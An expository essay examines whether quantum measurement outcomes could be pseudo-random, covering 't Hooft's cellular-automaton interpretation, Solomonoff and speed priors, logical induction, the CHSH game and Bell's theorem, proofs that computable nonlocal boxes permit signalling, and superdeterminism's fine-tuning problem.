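A cellular automaton, such as Conway's Game of Life, is a grid of cells that all follow the same local rule. *Introducing the Computable Universe* (Zenil, 2012) traces the idea that the world is a cellular automaton to the computer pioneer Konrad Zuse. Stephen Wolfram later argued that very simple rules, perhaps even a single rule, could produce all the complexity we see.

His best-known example is rule 30, which repeatedly updates a row of black and white cells. If a cell's left neighbour is white, the cell is black at the next step when either it or its right neighbour is black. If the left neighbour is black, the cell is black at the next step only when it and its right neighbour are both white. When the row starts with a single black cell, that cell's successive colours are black, black, white, black, black, black, white, white, and they continue with no known pattern.

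Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if nobody can predict it faster than by running it step by step. Irreducibility is hard to establish. Zenil notes that some formula might give distant cells of the cellular automaton rule 30 directly, as one does for the binary digits of pi.

Even if rule 30 is irreducible, it can still be predicted in practice. Anyone who knows the rule and the first row can calculate n steps with roughly n² cell updates. If a lamp flashed once a second according to the middle cell, a laptop could predict the flashes for a very long time. Irreducibility would make quantum outcomes harder to predict if each one depended on the state of the entire universe, since no computer inside the universe could simulate all of it in time. A pseudo-random generator can be unpredictable without a calculation of that size, as long as its seed is secret.

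Gerard 't Hooft has tied the idea much more closely to quantum theory, at greatest length in *The Cellular Automaton Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics* (2014). In his interpretation, the universe is in exactly one "ontological" state at every moment. *Probability theory as a physical theory points to superdeterminism* (2018) describes the dynamics as a permutation of these states at each time step, so each state has exactly one successor.

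Suppose there are three ontological states, and the law takes 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 1. A physicist who thinks state 1 has probability 0.9 and state 2 has probability 0.1 can write this as a quantum superposition,

√0.9 |1⟩ + √0.1 |2⟩.

One step later, it becomes

√0.9 |2⟩ + √0.1 |3⟩.

The coefficients haven't changed, a point central to 't Hooft's *The Ontology Conservation Law as an Alternative to the Many World Interpretation* (2019). Their squares are still the probabilities she started with, so the Born rule reflects her ignorance of the starting state. The universe was never in a superposition. On this account, when physicists prepare a beam of particles in one quantum state, they really prepare many different ontological states, so the results differ.

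The three-state example is much simpler than real physics. A photon that can take two paths shows interference, so "on the upper path" and "on the lower path" can't both be ontological states, and the theory has to identify other states that are. In *Discreteness and Determinism in Superstrings* (2012), 't Hooft admits that the known theorems make a simple automaton unlikely to work. He gets around Bell's theorem by having the automaton also determine the experimenters' choices, an idea known as superdeterminism. *Rethinking Superdeterminism* (2019) calls the existing models simple toys and says the challenge is to make the theory predictive, which requires a measure over the universe's possible starting states.

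Whether the outcomes would be pseudo-random also depends on that measure. In a reversible automaton, two different starting states never lead to the same later state, so if coin flips set a billion cells at the start, the automaton's state still contains a billion bits of randomness at any later time. But if the starting state has a short description, so does every later state, because we can specify it by giving the starting state, the rule and the number of steps. In an infinite world, an automaton therefore gives computable outcomes only if we also assume a simple starting state.

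### Geiger counters and lava lamps

One participant in an online forum went further, claiming that a program of a couple of thousand bits could generate a world that fits all our observations. The participant concluded that the random-looking behaviour of Geiger counters, lava lamps and gases must be pseudo-random.

Others replied that quantum mechanics needs no seed, because a short program can compute every branch and still leave each physicist uncertain about which branch she is in. This reply shows that the claim is ambiguous, since a program can fit our observations either by generating a world that contains them somewhere or by printing the observations themselves. A program that computes every branch only generates such a world, so it gives no reason to think that any one record has a hidden pattern.

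The claim that a short program prints our own record is a much stronger conjecture. If photons at the fair mirror behave like coin flips, the usual counting argument shows that the probability that some program of up to 3,000 bits prints the actual record of a million photons is less than 2⁻⁹⁹⁶⁹⁹⁹. So the claim that a few thousand bits could generate all we observe assumes that the outcomes are pseudo-random, and can't be used to argue that they are.

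Some participants objected to the branching reply, arguing that a program for the wave function would give the wrong frequencies if all observers counted equally. This is the familiar problem of justifying squared amplitudes as weights. A collapse theory avoids the problem by postulating the probabilities, and a pseudo-random generator can avoid it by using its bits to produce outcomes at matching frequencies.

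The lava lamp is a less clear case than the Geiger counter, which turns the decay of a single nucleus into an audible click. The blobs in a lamp follow roughly classical laws that magnify tiny differences in temperature and flow. Some of their unpredictability comes from unmeasured details, and one participant said they didn't know how much comes from quantum events.

Another reply was that even if a pattern exists, it might be useless. If calculating the next click requires simulating the entire universe, we can treat the click as random for every practical purpose. Someone who believes in pseudo-randomness can accept this. The dispute then makes no difference to a person deciding whether to bet on the next photon, though it still matters a great deal for an ideal predictor such as Solomonoff's.

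### Does simplicity favour a generator?

The most tempting argument for pseudo-randomness uses the Solomonoff prior M, which halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length. A particular random record of a million photons takes about a million bits to describe, while a generator and its seed might take about a thousand, so the prior seems to favor the generator by a factor of roughly 2⁹⁹⁹⁰⁰⁰.

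We should instead compare the generator with a short program that specifies the probabilities and reads random bits as it runs. Schmidhuber's 1997 paper describes something close to this, a short algorithm that encodes probable next states with few bits and improbable ones with many. A program that reads random bits is also usually shorter than its pseudo-random counterpart, because making it pseudo-random requires adding a generator.

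Suppose the program that copies random bits to the output is 100 bits long, and the program for a pseudo-random generator is 1,000 bits long plus a 256-bit seed. Before any data arrive, the copying program has a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰. The generator has a weight of 2⁻¹²⁵⁶ for each seed, or 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ for all 2²⁵⁶ seeds together. The odds are therefore 2⁹⁰⁰ to 1 in favor of the copying program over this generator.

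Even a determinist who excludes programs that read random bits should expect a patternless record. Under the deterministic prior, programs with built-in records together imitate a fair coin with little overhead. For a million photons, the overhead is at most about 29 bits plus the length of the print instruction. If that instruction takes 100 bits, these programs together still outweigh the generator by a factor of about 2⁸⁷¹.

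Other generators may be shorter. Rule 30 started from a single black cell might take only a little more code than copying, so the initial odds against it would be much less extreme. But anyone can run rule 30 and compare its output with the data. The generators that remain plausible after such checks have longer programs or too many possible seeds to try.

### What a 256-bit seed does to different predictors

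Suppose the fair mirror follows the generator with the 256-bit seed. A 1,256-bit program then prints the entire record, so M's total log loss cannot exceed 1,256 bits. Someone who trusts the Born rule incurs a log loss of a million bits on a million photons.

At first, M predicts like the Born rule. Each photon rules out about half of the remaining seeds, so after 276 photons the chance that any wrong seed still fits is about one in a million. Someone who knew the generator's code and had unlimited time could then predict every later outcome. But M must also infer which generator is at work. At this stage the copying program has a much greater weight than the one surviving seed, so M's predictions stay close to the Born rule's.

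After n photons, the copying program has a weight of 2^(−(100 + n)) on the actual record, while the program with the correct seed stays at 2⁻¹²⁵⁶. The weights are equal when n is 1,156, and M then assigns the correct next result a probability of about 0.75, halfway between the generator's certainty and the coin's 0.5. Ten photons later, the odds in favour of the generator are 1,024 to 1, and the probability is about 0.9995. M's total loss on all photons after the 1,156th is about one bit. (These figures leave out all other programs, which could only reduce the total loss.) Schmidhuber (2003), in *The New AI*, mentions the general result that such a predictor soon stops making errors if the source is deterministic.

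At the 90/10 mirror, each photon carries only 0.469 bits of surprise, so the switch would take about 2,500 photons.

A predictor with limited time can't find the seed by trying every possible one, because there are about 1.2 × 10⁷⁷. A computer that tried 10¹⁸ seeds a second would need more than 10⁴¹ times the present age of the universe. A quantum computer using Grover's search algorithm would need only about the square root of the number of steps, but that is still some 3 × 10³⁸. A flaw in the generator might allow a faster method, but if there is no flaw, a physicist's best prediction for each photon remains a probability of one half.

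Such a physicist can't tell which seeds fit the data, so no experiment she can perform changes her odds between this generator and real chance by much. The simplicity argument would therefore strongly favour the generator only for someone who had already found the pattern.

### Logical induction

A physicist who knew the generator and its seed could still be unable to calculate a distant output in time. Her uncertainty would then be about mathematics, which ordinary probability theory doesn't allow for. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) develops a theory of this kind of uncertainty, based on an algorithm that assigns a probability to every sentence in a formal language and revises these probabilities day by day, while a slower process proves theorems.

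They treat the probabilities as prices in a market. For each sentence, there is a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. A probability of 0.15 means that anyone can buy or sell the share for 15 cents. The algorithm has to set prices so that no trader who follows a polynomial-time strategy and risks only a limited amount can make unlimited profits. (Polynomial time means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the day number.)

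Suppose that on day n the market prices a share that pays $1 if the sentence "digit number 10ⁿ of pi is a 7" is true. No known method could calculate that digit in time polynomial in n. If the price stays at 15 cents and a tenth of the digits are 7s, a trader can sell a share every day. Over 1,000 digits, the trader takes in $150 and pays out about $100. A trader who continued this way, with a limit on the number of unsettled bets, would earn unlimited profits. To prevent this, the algorithm has to bring the price down towards 10 cents. The price can't stay below 10 cents either, because a trader could then profit in the same way by buying shares.

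The argument works only if 7s make up a tenth of every selection of digits that a fast trader could specify. If 7s were more common on even-numbered days, a trader could bet on those days, and the prices would have to reflect the pattern. In this theory, a sequence is pseudo-random when no such selection changes the long-run frequency, and the probabilities then converge to that frequency, even though the sequence is deterministic and involves no real chance. A logical inductor could therefore assign Born probabilities to the outputs of a hidden generator as long as it found no pattern in them.

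It wouldn't do so forever if the seed had a fixed length and the generator were fast. One possible trader has the correct 256-bit seed built into its strategy, so it can calculate every output in polynomial time. It would earn unlimited profits if the price of "the next photon goes through" stayed at 50 cents. The prices therefore have to follow the generator eventually, just as M's predictions do. This doesn't happen with the sentences about pi, because each new digit takes far longer to calculate than the last. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees apply only in the long run, with poor bounds on how long that is. For a 256-bit seed, the theory doesn't ensure that the prices would change within a human lifetime.

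### Speed priors

Schmidhuber's predictions rely on a different prior from Solomonoff's. It comes from his program FAST, which works in phases. In phase i, FAST runs every program p of up to i bits for 2^(i − ℓ(p)) steps, where ℓ(p) is the program's length. Each phase takes about twice as long as the one before and gets half the weight. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, show that, up to a constant factor, a program that takes t steps to print the data ends up with a weight of

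2^(−2ℓ(p)) / t.

The 2 in the exponent penalises randomness heavily, because each random bit that a program reads divides its weight by four but only doubles the number of possible records. Filan and colleagues also define a variant with weights of 2^(−ℓ(p)) / t, in which each random bit halves the weight.

The table gives the total weight of all possible records of n photons, for the copying program and for the generator with all its seeds. It omits running times, which would reduce both columns by similar factors under the two speed priors.

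| Prior | Copying program, all records | Generator, all seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Solomonoff | 2⁻¹⁰⁰ | 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ |
| Schmidhuber's speed prior | 2^(−(200 + n)) | 2⁻²²⁵⁶ |
| Filan and colleagues' variant | 2⁻¹⁰⁰ | 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ |

Under Schmidhuber's prior, the generator is favored over real chance after 2,056 photons, regardless of their outcomes. Someone who accepts this prior should therefore expect long records to be pseudo-random before seeing any. Under the other two priors, real chance remains favored until the data match a seed. A preference for fast programs is therefore not enough to support Schmidhuber's predictions, which depend on his extra penalty for random bits.

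He justifies the penalty by postulating that histories that take longer than t to compute should have a total probability of at most about 1/t. In his original version, t is the time FAST needs while computing everything, and FAST takes exponentially long to reach a random record. In *The New AI*, t is the time needed "by any method". A random record then takes little time, because a long program with the record built in can print it quickly. Filan and colleagues prove that their variant satisfies this second version. Whether the postulate favours pseudo-randomness therefore depends on whether we count the time to compute one history or all of them together, and we have no physical reason to choose either.

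If a polynomial-time program prints the data, a predictor that uses either speed prior makes a number of errors over n steps that grows only with log n. The guarantees differ for random data. If a program can estimate the probabilities in polynomial time, a predictor that uses the variant makes at most about √(n log n) more errors than someone who knows them. Filan and colleagues found no such bound for Schmidhuber's prior and suspect that there isn't one. His prior suits a world without chance, and it may predict poorly if the Born rule is exactly right.

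Unlike M, both speed priors are computable, though not in polynomial time. The known methods take exponential time for Schmidhuber's prior and doubly exponential time for the variant. For data printed by some polynomial-time program, however, Filan and colleagues show that a computer can approximate Schmidhuber's prior in polynomial time. This result does not show that a speed prior could feasibly crack every fast generator, because the running time in their proof includes a factor of 2^(2ℓ(p)), where p is the program that prints the data. For the 1,256-bit program at the fair mirror, that factor is 2²⁵¹², or about 10⁷⁵⁶, far more than the number of seeds.

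## What Bell's theorem demands of a computable deterministic world

A pseudo-random generator could imitate the clicks of single photons at a mirror. Entangled pairs are harder to imitate, because the results in two distant laboratories are correlated in a way that depends on what physicists choose to measure in both. In 1964 John Bell proved that no instructions carried by the particles can produce all these correlations if each particle responds only to its own measurement and the choices of measurement are unrelated to the instructions. The proof applies whether or not the instructions are computable, but requiring them to be computable adds a further difficulty.

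### A game that entangled players win too often

Alice and Bob play as a team from distant laboratories. In each round, a referee flips a fair coin for each player to choose their questions, x for Alice and y for Bob, each 0 or 1. Alice answers with a bit a and Bob with a bit b, and they can't communicate during the round. If both questions are 1, they win if their answers differ. Otherwise, they win if their answers are the same.

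They may agree on any plan beforehand. A plan fixes Alice's answers to her two questions, a₀ and a₁, and Bob's to his, b₀ and b₁. To win every time, they would need

a₀ = b₀, a₀ = b₁, a₁ = b₀ and a₁ ≠ b₁.

The first three conditions make all four answers equal, which contradicts the fourth. Every plan therefore loses on at least one of the four pairs of questions, and the team wins at most 75% of the time. Always answering 0 achieves this. Picking a plan at random doesn't help, and neither do private coin flips, because the result is an average over plans that each win at most 75%. Physicists call this limit the CHSH inequality, after John Clauser, Michael Horne, Abner Shimony and Richard Holt, who published it in 1969. (It is the same as the limit of 2 on the sum of four correlations. A sum of S corresponds to a winning probability of ½ + S/8.)

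Alice and Bob can do better with entangled particles. *The lesson of causal discovery algorithms for quantum correlations* (Wood and Spekkens, 2012) describes a suitable experiment on pairs of particles with spin. Measuring a particle's spin along any axis gives one of two results. If the angle between Alice's axis and Bob's is θ, their results agree with probability cos²(θ/2). Alice measures along the vertical axis for question 0 and the horizontal axis for question 1. Bob uses the two axes 45 degrees to either side of the vertical.

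For three of the four pairs of questions, the axes are 45 degrees apart, so the answers agree with probability cos² 22.5°, or about 0.854. When both questions are 1, the axes are 135 degrees apart and the answers differ with the same probability. The team therefore wins about 85.4% of the time, the most quantum mechanics allows, as Islam and Wehner (2012) note in *Computability limits non-local correlations*. Neither player can use the particles to send a message, because each sees equal numbers of 0s and 1s whatever the other measures.

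### What the 75% limit assumes

One assumption is locality, meaning that Alice's answer doesn't depend on Bob's question, or Bob's on hers. A theory that drops locality must include a faster-than-light influence, as Bohm's theory does.

Measurement independence is the assumption that the referee's questions are uncorrelated with the plan. If they were correlated, the particles could carry a plan that wins on exactly the questions the referee will ask. Theories that drop this assumption are called superdeterministic.

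The argument also assumes that each measurement has a single result. If Alice gets both answers, in different branches, then a₀ and a₁ don't stand for definite bits, and the four conditions don't apply.

The 75% limit doesn't depend on determinism. It also applies to chance events that happen separately in the two laboratories, so a collapse theory also has to let the two results depend on each other in some way that the particles' shared past doesn't explain. Landsman concludes that a deterministic theory with a single world can agree with the Born rule only if it gives up either locality at the level of the hidden variables or the freedom of the settings.

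A program that receives both questions can still output answers that win 85.4% of the time, and an environment for AIXI could be such a program. Bell's theorem restricts how a program could distribute its computation across a space in which no influence travels faster than light.

### How a computable box gives itself away

A short program can win every round of the game if it drops locality. Let r(n) be the nth bit from a pseudo-random generator. In round n, Alice's measuring device, which we can treat as a sealed box, gives the answer r(n). Bob's box gives the same answer, unless both questions are 1, when it gives the opposite one. (Islam and Wehner describe this construction with truly random bits. To bring the winning rate down to the quantum level, the program could also reverse Bob's answer in a pseudo-random 14.6% of the rounds.)

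Bob's box has to receive Alice's question through a hidden channel, but Bob sees only what look like coin flips. If he chooses question 1 in every round, his box gives r(n) when Alice's question is 0 and the opposite when it is 1. If he has also worked out the generator, he already knows r(n), so he learns her question at once, however far away she is.

Bendersky, Senno and colleagues (2016) prove a general version of this in *Non-signaling deterministic models for non-local correlations have to be uncomputable*. They suppose that two computable functions, A(x, y, n) and B(x, y, n), give Alice's and Bob's answers in round n. If the boxes beat the 75% limit in the long run, at least one of the functions, say Bob's, must depend on the other player's question in infinitely many rounds. Otherwise the boxes would be local in all but finitely many rounds, and finitely many rounds can't affect a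 long-run average.

Bob doesn't know the function B, so he has to learn it. He assumes that some program computes it within a known time limit t, which may grow with n. He lists all the programs that meet the limit and always uses the first one that fits the answers so far. After finitely many changes, he settles on a program that fits forever. Computer scientists call this learning by enumeration. Bob needs the time limit because no method can learn every computable function in this way.

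Bob needs to know Alice's questions to test a program against the data, but the protocol is meant to let him find out what she is sending. Alice and Bob therefore agree in advance on a schedule with two kinds of rounds. In a learning round, the schedule gives both questions, and Bob uses the result to update his guess at the program. In a signalling round, the schedule tells Alice to use a particular bit of her message as her question. Bob looks for a question whose answer, according to his current program, depends on her bit. If he finds one, he asks it and works out her bit from the answer.

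A regular schedule could fail. If Alice and Bob used the odd rounds for learning and the even ones for signalling, Bob might settle on a program that is right in every odd round and wrong in every even one. The schedule has to be random to time-limited machines, meaning no betting strategy that runs within the limit t can win unlimited money on it. Alice and Bob don't need a truly random source, because a program can compute such a schedule if it can run for about n³ log t(n) times as long as t.

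The proof that the protocol works uses the gambler twice. Suppose Bob's final program were wrong infinitely often about some pair of questions. From some point on, the schedule could never call for that pair in a learning round where the program was wrong, or Bob would have dropped the program. A gambler who ran Bob's program alongside the true one could identify the rounds where Bob's was wrong about that pair and bet that the schedule would not call for it. With a one-bit message, the schedule has five possible entries, so spreading the money evenly over the other four would multiply it by 5/4 each time. The gambler's money would grow without limit, which contradicts the choice of schedule. A similar argument shows that each bit of the message comes up infinitely often in rounds where Bob can read it.

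Bob therefore receives the message after some finite time. If a trillion rounds were enough and each took a microsecond, he would have it in less than 12 days, so the message would travel faster than light if he were more than 12 light days away. Bendersky and colleagues conclude that nature has truly unpredictable processes if nobody can send such signals. Their proof supports a weaker conclusion, that boxes of this kind can't have all four of these properties: being deterministic, being computable within a limit that the players can guess, beating the 75% limit and being useless for signalling.

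### Earlier and later arguments from compressibility

Yurtsever (1999) had already argued in *Quantum Mechanics and Algorithmic Randomness* that a hidden random-number generator would allow signals faster than light. He points out that looking for repeated records wouldn't expose the generator in practice, because with a one-megabyte seed, physicists might have to collect more than 2^(2²³) records to be sure of a repeat.

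In his protocol, Alice and Bob measure many entangled pairs along the same axis and get identical strings after Alice flips each of her bits. The protocol assumes that these strings are compressible. Bob sends a 0 by keeping his axis fixed and a 1 by varying it at random. Varying the axis is supposed to make Alice's string incompressible as well as his own. No program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity exactly, so Alice uses an approximation to Chaitin's constant, Ω, to test whether her string has a short program.

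Yurtsever left the detailed proof to a later paper, which Landsman reports never appeared. *The algorithmic randomness of quantum measurements* (2017) objects that he never showed that the channel could carry any information. In the boxes with the generator r(n), for example, Alice's answers are always r(n), so her string has a short description whatever Bob does. Bob can't send her anything by scrambling his settings, although she can send him messages once he has learned the generator. Yurtsever was right that a hidden generator creates a risk of signalling, but compressible results alone don't provide the channel he described.

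Wolf (2017), in *An All-Or-Nothing Flavor to the Church-Turing Hypothesis*, starts from the settings instead. Suppose that Alice's and Bob's lists of n questions are incompressible and independent, and that their boxes win every round. In about half of the rounds, Bob's question is 0, so the answers must agree. In the others, whether they must agree depends on Alice's question. Someone who knows Bob's questions therefore needs about n/2 more bits to describe where the answers agree. The two lists of answers determine this pattern, so their descriptions, given Bob's questions, must add up to at least n/2 bits.

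Wolf states no-signalling in terms of compression. If we already know Bob's questions, knowing Alice's doesn't help to shorten the description of his answers. But Alice's answers, together with both lists of questions, determine Bob's answers. So Bob's answers, given his own questions, can't take more bits to describe than Alice's answers do. Her answers therefore contain at least n/4 bits for n rounds, or 250,000 for a million rounds, and no finite program can print them all. Wolf also shows that the answers remain uncomputable even for someone who has the questions, so their uncomputable content isn't just copied from the questions.

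Real particles don't win every round, and in *Causality*, Baumeler and Wolf (2016) found that a winning rate of 85% was too low for their proof. They therefore used a longer game with m questions for each player. The players must give the same answer to neighbouring questions around a circle, except at one place, where their answers must differ. With m = 10, any classical plan loses at least 5% of the rounds, but entangled particles lose only about 0.6%. For large enough m, Alice's answers then contain at least n/(6m) bits.

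The argument shows that uncomputability spreads from the measurement settings to the results. In Wolf's words, either no device in nature can produce uncomputable sequences "or even a single photon can do it". This doesn't refute someone who believes in a fully computable universe, because the physicists' settings would then be computable too, making the theorem's premise false. The same exception follows from Baumeler and Wolf's definition of locality, under which the record automatically counts as local if the settings or the results have negligible complexity.

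Islam and Wehner show that no-signalling doesn't imply computability either. They imagine two players, each with a box. One player enters a program x and the other enters an input y, and the boxes' answers agree or differ according to whether x halts on y. Each answer on its own is a fair coin flip, so the players can't use the boxes to send messages. But if they meet and compare answers, they have solved a case of the halting problem. A world without such devices must therefore exclude some correlations that no-signalling permits.

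### How far the signalling theorem reaches

Bendersky and colleagues' protocol fails if Alice and Bob guess too low a time limit. Bendersky and colleagues defend the existence of a limit by noting that a system of mass m can perform at most 2mc²/πħ computational steps per second, or about 5 × 10⁵⁰ for one kilogram. This would be a good reason to expect a limit if matter in the laboratory did the computing. But if the whole universe is the output of a program, the speed bound on machines made of matter doesn't apply to whatever runs it.

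Bob also never knows when he has finished learning, because his program may predict correctly for a billion rounds and still fail in the next one. Bendersky and colleagues state that, without some knowledge of B, nobody can bound the waiting time in advance. For a flawless generator with a 256-bit seed, learning by enumeration would be as hopeless as any other search through the seeds. Only computational difficulty would then prevent signalling, just as it prevents someone from breaking a good cipher.

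Someone who believes in a hidden generator could accept this. Landsman argues that no-signalling is not absolute even in ordinary quantum mechanics, because an extremely improbable run of results could depart from the usual frequencies and allow a signal. He compares it to the second law of thermodynamics, which a gas could violate by chance. In a pseudo-random world, signalling would require a difficult calculation, and an observer with unlimited computing time could signal at will.

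The most serious limitation is the assumption that the boxes' answers depend only on the two questions and the round number. In a computed universe, the answers could also depend on the temperature of the room, on earlier rounds, or on what Bob has written in his notebook. The program that generates such a universe also carries out every step that Alice's and Bob's computers take to produce their schedule. No schedule they compute could be unpredictable to the program as a whole, so it could let Bob learn one rule in the learning rounds and then make the boxes follow another in the signalling rounds.

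The proof doesn't rule out a world that behaves this way, though such a world would be strange, since its particles would have to respond differently to two kinds of rounds that look alike in the laboratory. In effect, the proof assumes a computational form of measurement independence, in which the mechanism behind the particles can't predict the experimenters' choices.

### Random starting points and branches

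The signalling theorem doesn't apply to Bohm's theory because the unpredictable bits come from the particles' starting positions rather than from a program. In the theory, a hidden influence passes between the laboratories, but Bob can't learn to exploit it if the starting positions of successive pairs follow no computable pattern. Bendersky and colleagues give this as the reason their result doesn't conflict with the theory.

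Bohm's theory has to give up computable outcomes to prevent signalling. Landsman points out that agreeing with the Born rule on average over starting positions isn't enough. If a program chose the position for each pair within a computable time limit, the average could agree and the signalling protocol would still work.

On the branching reading, a program can compute the whole quantum state without sending anything faster than light. If Alice and Bob both receive question 0, each of them gets both answers. When they meet to compare answers, they agree in two branches of weight 0.427 each and differ in two of weight 0.073 each. No single answer in one laboratory had to fit a single answer in the other when they measured. The joint state still can't be split into a separate state for each laboratory, so some philosophers hesitate to call this reading fully local.

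### Correlated choices

Superdeterminism is the remaining way to have a single local world in which a short program fixes every result. The program would also have to fix the measurement settings and make them correlate with the hidden variables.

Determinism alone doesn't produce that correlation. Suppose a program uses the digits of pi to choose the settings and a separate generator to prepare the particles. The settings and the particles are both determined, but they are unrelated for all practical purposes. Bell similarly argued that even a deterministic machine could choose settings freely enough. If a setting depends on whether the millionth digit of some number is odd or even, the setting reveals which, but that information is unlikely to matter for anything else.

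Landsman replies that this leaves a loophole. If either player's settings follow a program that runs within a computable time limit, a local model can reproduce the results. For example, the particles could carry the program for Alice's settings, and Bob's particle could then compute her setting without receiving a signal. Landsman shows that such a model is possible, but Bell argued that it is unlikely. His argument still has force, since the particles would need the right program for every method of choosing settings experimenters might think of.

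The correlation between the plan and the questions can be weak. For each of the four pairs of questions, two plans lose only on that pair, and reversing all four answers turns one into the other. Under measurement independence, a plan chosen uniformly at random from these eight loses 25% of the time. If the plan instead has a 14.6% chance of losing on the questions the referee is about to ask, the team wins 85.4% of the time, even though every answer is still local and fixed in advance. On average, the plan then carries only about 0.046 bits of information about each pair of questions.

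't Hooft accepts such correlations as a consequence of his cellular automaton, which determines the settings along with the outcomes. An experimenter who had chosen a different setting would have had a different past, going back to the beginning of the universe, so we have no reason to assume that the particle would have been in the same hidden state. 't Hooft thinks a theory should specify what happens from any starting state, but he doesn't require that we can change a setting and leave everything else as it was.

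In *Rethinking Superdeterminism*, the physicists Sabine Hossenfelder and Tim Palmer reject the common objection that superdeterminism takes away free will, since free will is no easier to reconcile with ordinary deterministic physics. They also dispute that the starting state must be a conspiracy, because calling it improbable requires a probability distribution over possible universes, and we have only ever observed one. Hossenfelder emphasizes that the law governing a particle may depend on what the detector is set to measure when the particle arrives, so we don't have to describe the correlation as a detailed arrangement made at the big bang.

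Palmer has proposed a specific reason why some alternatives don't exist. In his theory, quantum states are defined only if certain quantities, such as squared amplitudes, are rational numbers. A measurement along an axis at an angle θ to the particle's spin then requires cos θ to be rational. If we draw three axes as points on a sphere, the angles between them obey

cos c = cos a × cos b + sin a × sin b × cos γ,

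where a, b and c are the sides of the triangle and γ is the angle opposite c. If cos a and cos b are rational and γ is a rational fraction of a full turn, cos c is usually irrational. So if two of the three measurements are possible for a particular particle, the third usually isn't. Bell's argument compares the answers the same particle would give to different questions, and Palmer denies that all those answers exist.

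The difficulty is that nobody can set an axis exactly, and every forbidden angle has permitted angles arbitrarily close to it. We would normally expect such a small change of angle to make little difference to the physics. Palmer answers that the ordinary distance between two angles is the wrong measure, and that a forbidden state is far from every permitted one in the geometry of his theory. His defence therefore depends on accepting that geometry, which Bell's theorem gives no reason to prefer.

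### Does superdeterminism undermine experiments?

Shimony, Horne and Clauser objected in 1976 that if we may explain correlations by hidden links to the experimenters' choices, we can dismiss the result of any experiment. Wood and Spekkens recall that tobacco companies once suggested that a gene might make people more likely both to smoke and to develop lung cancer. Medical researchers rule out that kind of explanation in a drug trial by tossing a coin to choose who gets the drug. If the coin tosses could share a hidden cause with the patients' recovery, we could learn nothing about the drug from the trial.

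Defenders reply that superdeterminism doesn't imply such links everywhere. A correlation might exist for entangled particles and disappear in large, warm systems such as patients, much as interference does. This is a fair answer to the claim that superdeterminism would make all science impossible, but so far it only describes what the theory would need to do. A convincing theory would have to derive where the correlations stop and explain why they let players win at most 85.4% of the time, when a stronger correlation with the questions would let them win every round.

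Someone who believes that outcomes are computable has more to explain. A short program for the universe might produce correlations between settings and particles, but there is no reason to expect a typical short program to produce exactly those needed to reproduce the quantum statistics. If someone found a simple program that did, the charge of conspiracy would lose most of its force, because the correlations would follow from the program. Until then, the explanation depends entirely on the assumption that such a program exists.

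### Why the hidden causes need fine-tuning

Wood and Spekkens make the complaint about conspiracy precise. They use causal models like Pearl's, with diagrams showing which variables influence which, but with probabilities in place of the noise terms. Researchers use such models to infer causes from data. A standard principle is that if two variables are independent, their independence should follow from the diagram and so persist when the model's parameters change. A model is fine-tuned if the independence holds only for special parameter values.

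For example, suppose A and B are separate coin flips and C is 1 only if both are 1. A and B are independent because neither influences the other and they have no common cause, and they would stay independent if the coins were biased. A model in which C comes first and influences both A and B, and B also influences A, can produce the same data, but only if B is 0 with probability exactly 2/3 when C is 0. If we change 2/3 to 0.7 and leave the other numbers alone, A and B become correlated. We would normally prefer the first model, just as someone who sees one chair doesn't assume a second is hidden exactly behind it.

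The data in the Bell game contain similar independences. The two questions are independent of each other, and neither player's answers depend on the other's question. Wood and Spekkens prove that any causal model of this kind that beats the 75% limit must be fine-tuned to preserve these independences. Their result covers faster-than-light influences, superdeterminism, and influences that run backwards in time without forming causal loops.

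In the generator model, Alice's question influences Bob's answer, but Bob can't detect this from his own answers alone because r(n) is 0 in exactly half the rounds. If r(n) were 0 in 60% of the rounds, Bob could ask question 1 and would get the answer 0 in 60% of the rounds where Alice asked question 0, but in only 40% of the rounds where she asked question 1.

In the superdeterministic model, each plan and its reversed version have to be equally common. Suppose instead that 60% of the plans had Alice answer 0 to question 0. When her question was 1, she would answer 0 in 51.4% of the rounds if Bob's question was 0, and in 48.6% if it was 1. Over many rounds, her results would reveal his settings. Superdeterminism replaces the faster-than-light influence with a correlation, but it needs the same kind of exact balance to hide that correlation.

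Fine-tuning isn't a contradiction, and Wood and Spekkens acknowledge that the methods they draw on are fallible. A physical process might explain the balance, as Valentini proposes for the equilibrium of Bohm's particles. Superdeterminists could look for a comparable process, but it would also have to act on whatever chooses the measurement settings, such as a coin, a digit of pi or a person.

In a computable world, balanced frequencies wouldn't be enough to prevent signalling. A generator that outputs exactly half 0s and half 1s passes Wood and Spekkens's test for signalling, which depends only on probabilities, but Bob can still work out Alice's questions once he has learned the generator. The program would have to hide every pattern that an observer could learn, or arrange the observers' choices so that they never use those patterns.

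## What experiments can show about randomness

A program that controlled both the particles and the experimenters' choices could produce results with a pattern that no one inside the world could detect. Even if no such program exists, a record of measurement results is weak evidence that chance produced them.

### Two kinds of randomness that are hard to tell apart

Barrett and Huttegger ask what an observer could learn from an endless record of fair quantum coin flips. They compare Martin-Löf randomness with a slightly weaker notion, Schnorr randomness. A Martin-Löf test is an algorithm that specifies smaller and smaller sets of suspicious sequences. The probability that a fair coin produces a sequence in the nth set is at most 2⁻ⁿ, and a sequence fails the test if it is in every set. In a Schnorr test, an algorithm must also be able to calculate each set's exact probability. Fewer tests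 meet this condition, so some sequences are Schnorr random but not Martin-Löf random. A fair coin has probability zero of producing one of these "gap" sequences.

Barrett and Huttegger prove that no algorithm can correctly report, for every infinite sequence, whether it is random in either sense. An algorithm that reports "random" must do so after reading finitely many digits, say the first thousand. It would give the same answer for a sequence with the same thousand digits followed by zeros forever, which is not random because a finite program can print it. They also prove that no algorithm can always determine whether a sequence is Martin-Löf random, even if we already know it is Schnorr random. An algorithm that reports "Martin-Löf random" after a thousand digits would give the same answer if those digits were followed by a gap sequence, which is Schnorr random but not Martin-Löf random.

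They then imagine a law of nature that always produces gap sequences, which are not truly random because a fair coin would never be expected to produce them. Barrett and Huttegger argue that an observer who gives this law any positive probability can never get evidence that favors real chance over it, even from the complete infinite record. The argument assumes that she can compute only what an ordinary computer can, and that she shouldn't give probability zero to a hypothesis she is considering. They accept that she can get evidence about frequencies if the data are statistically uniform.

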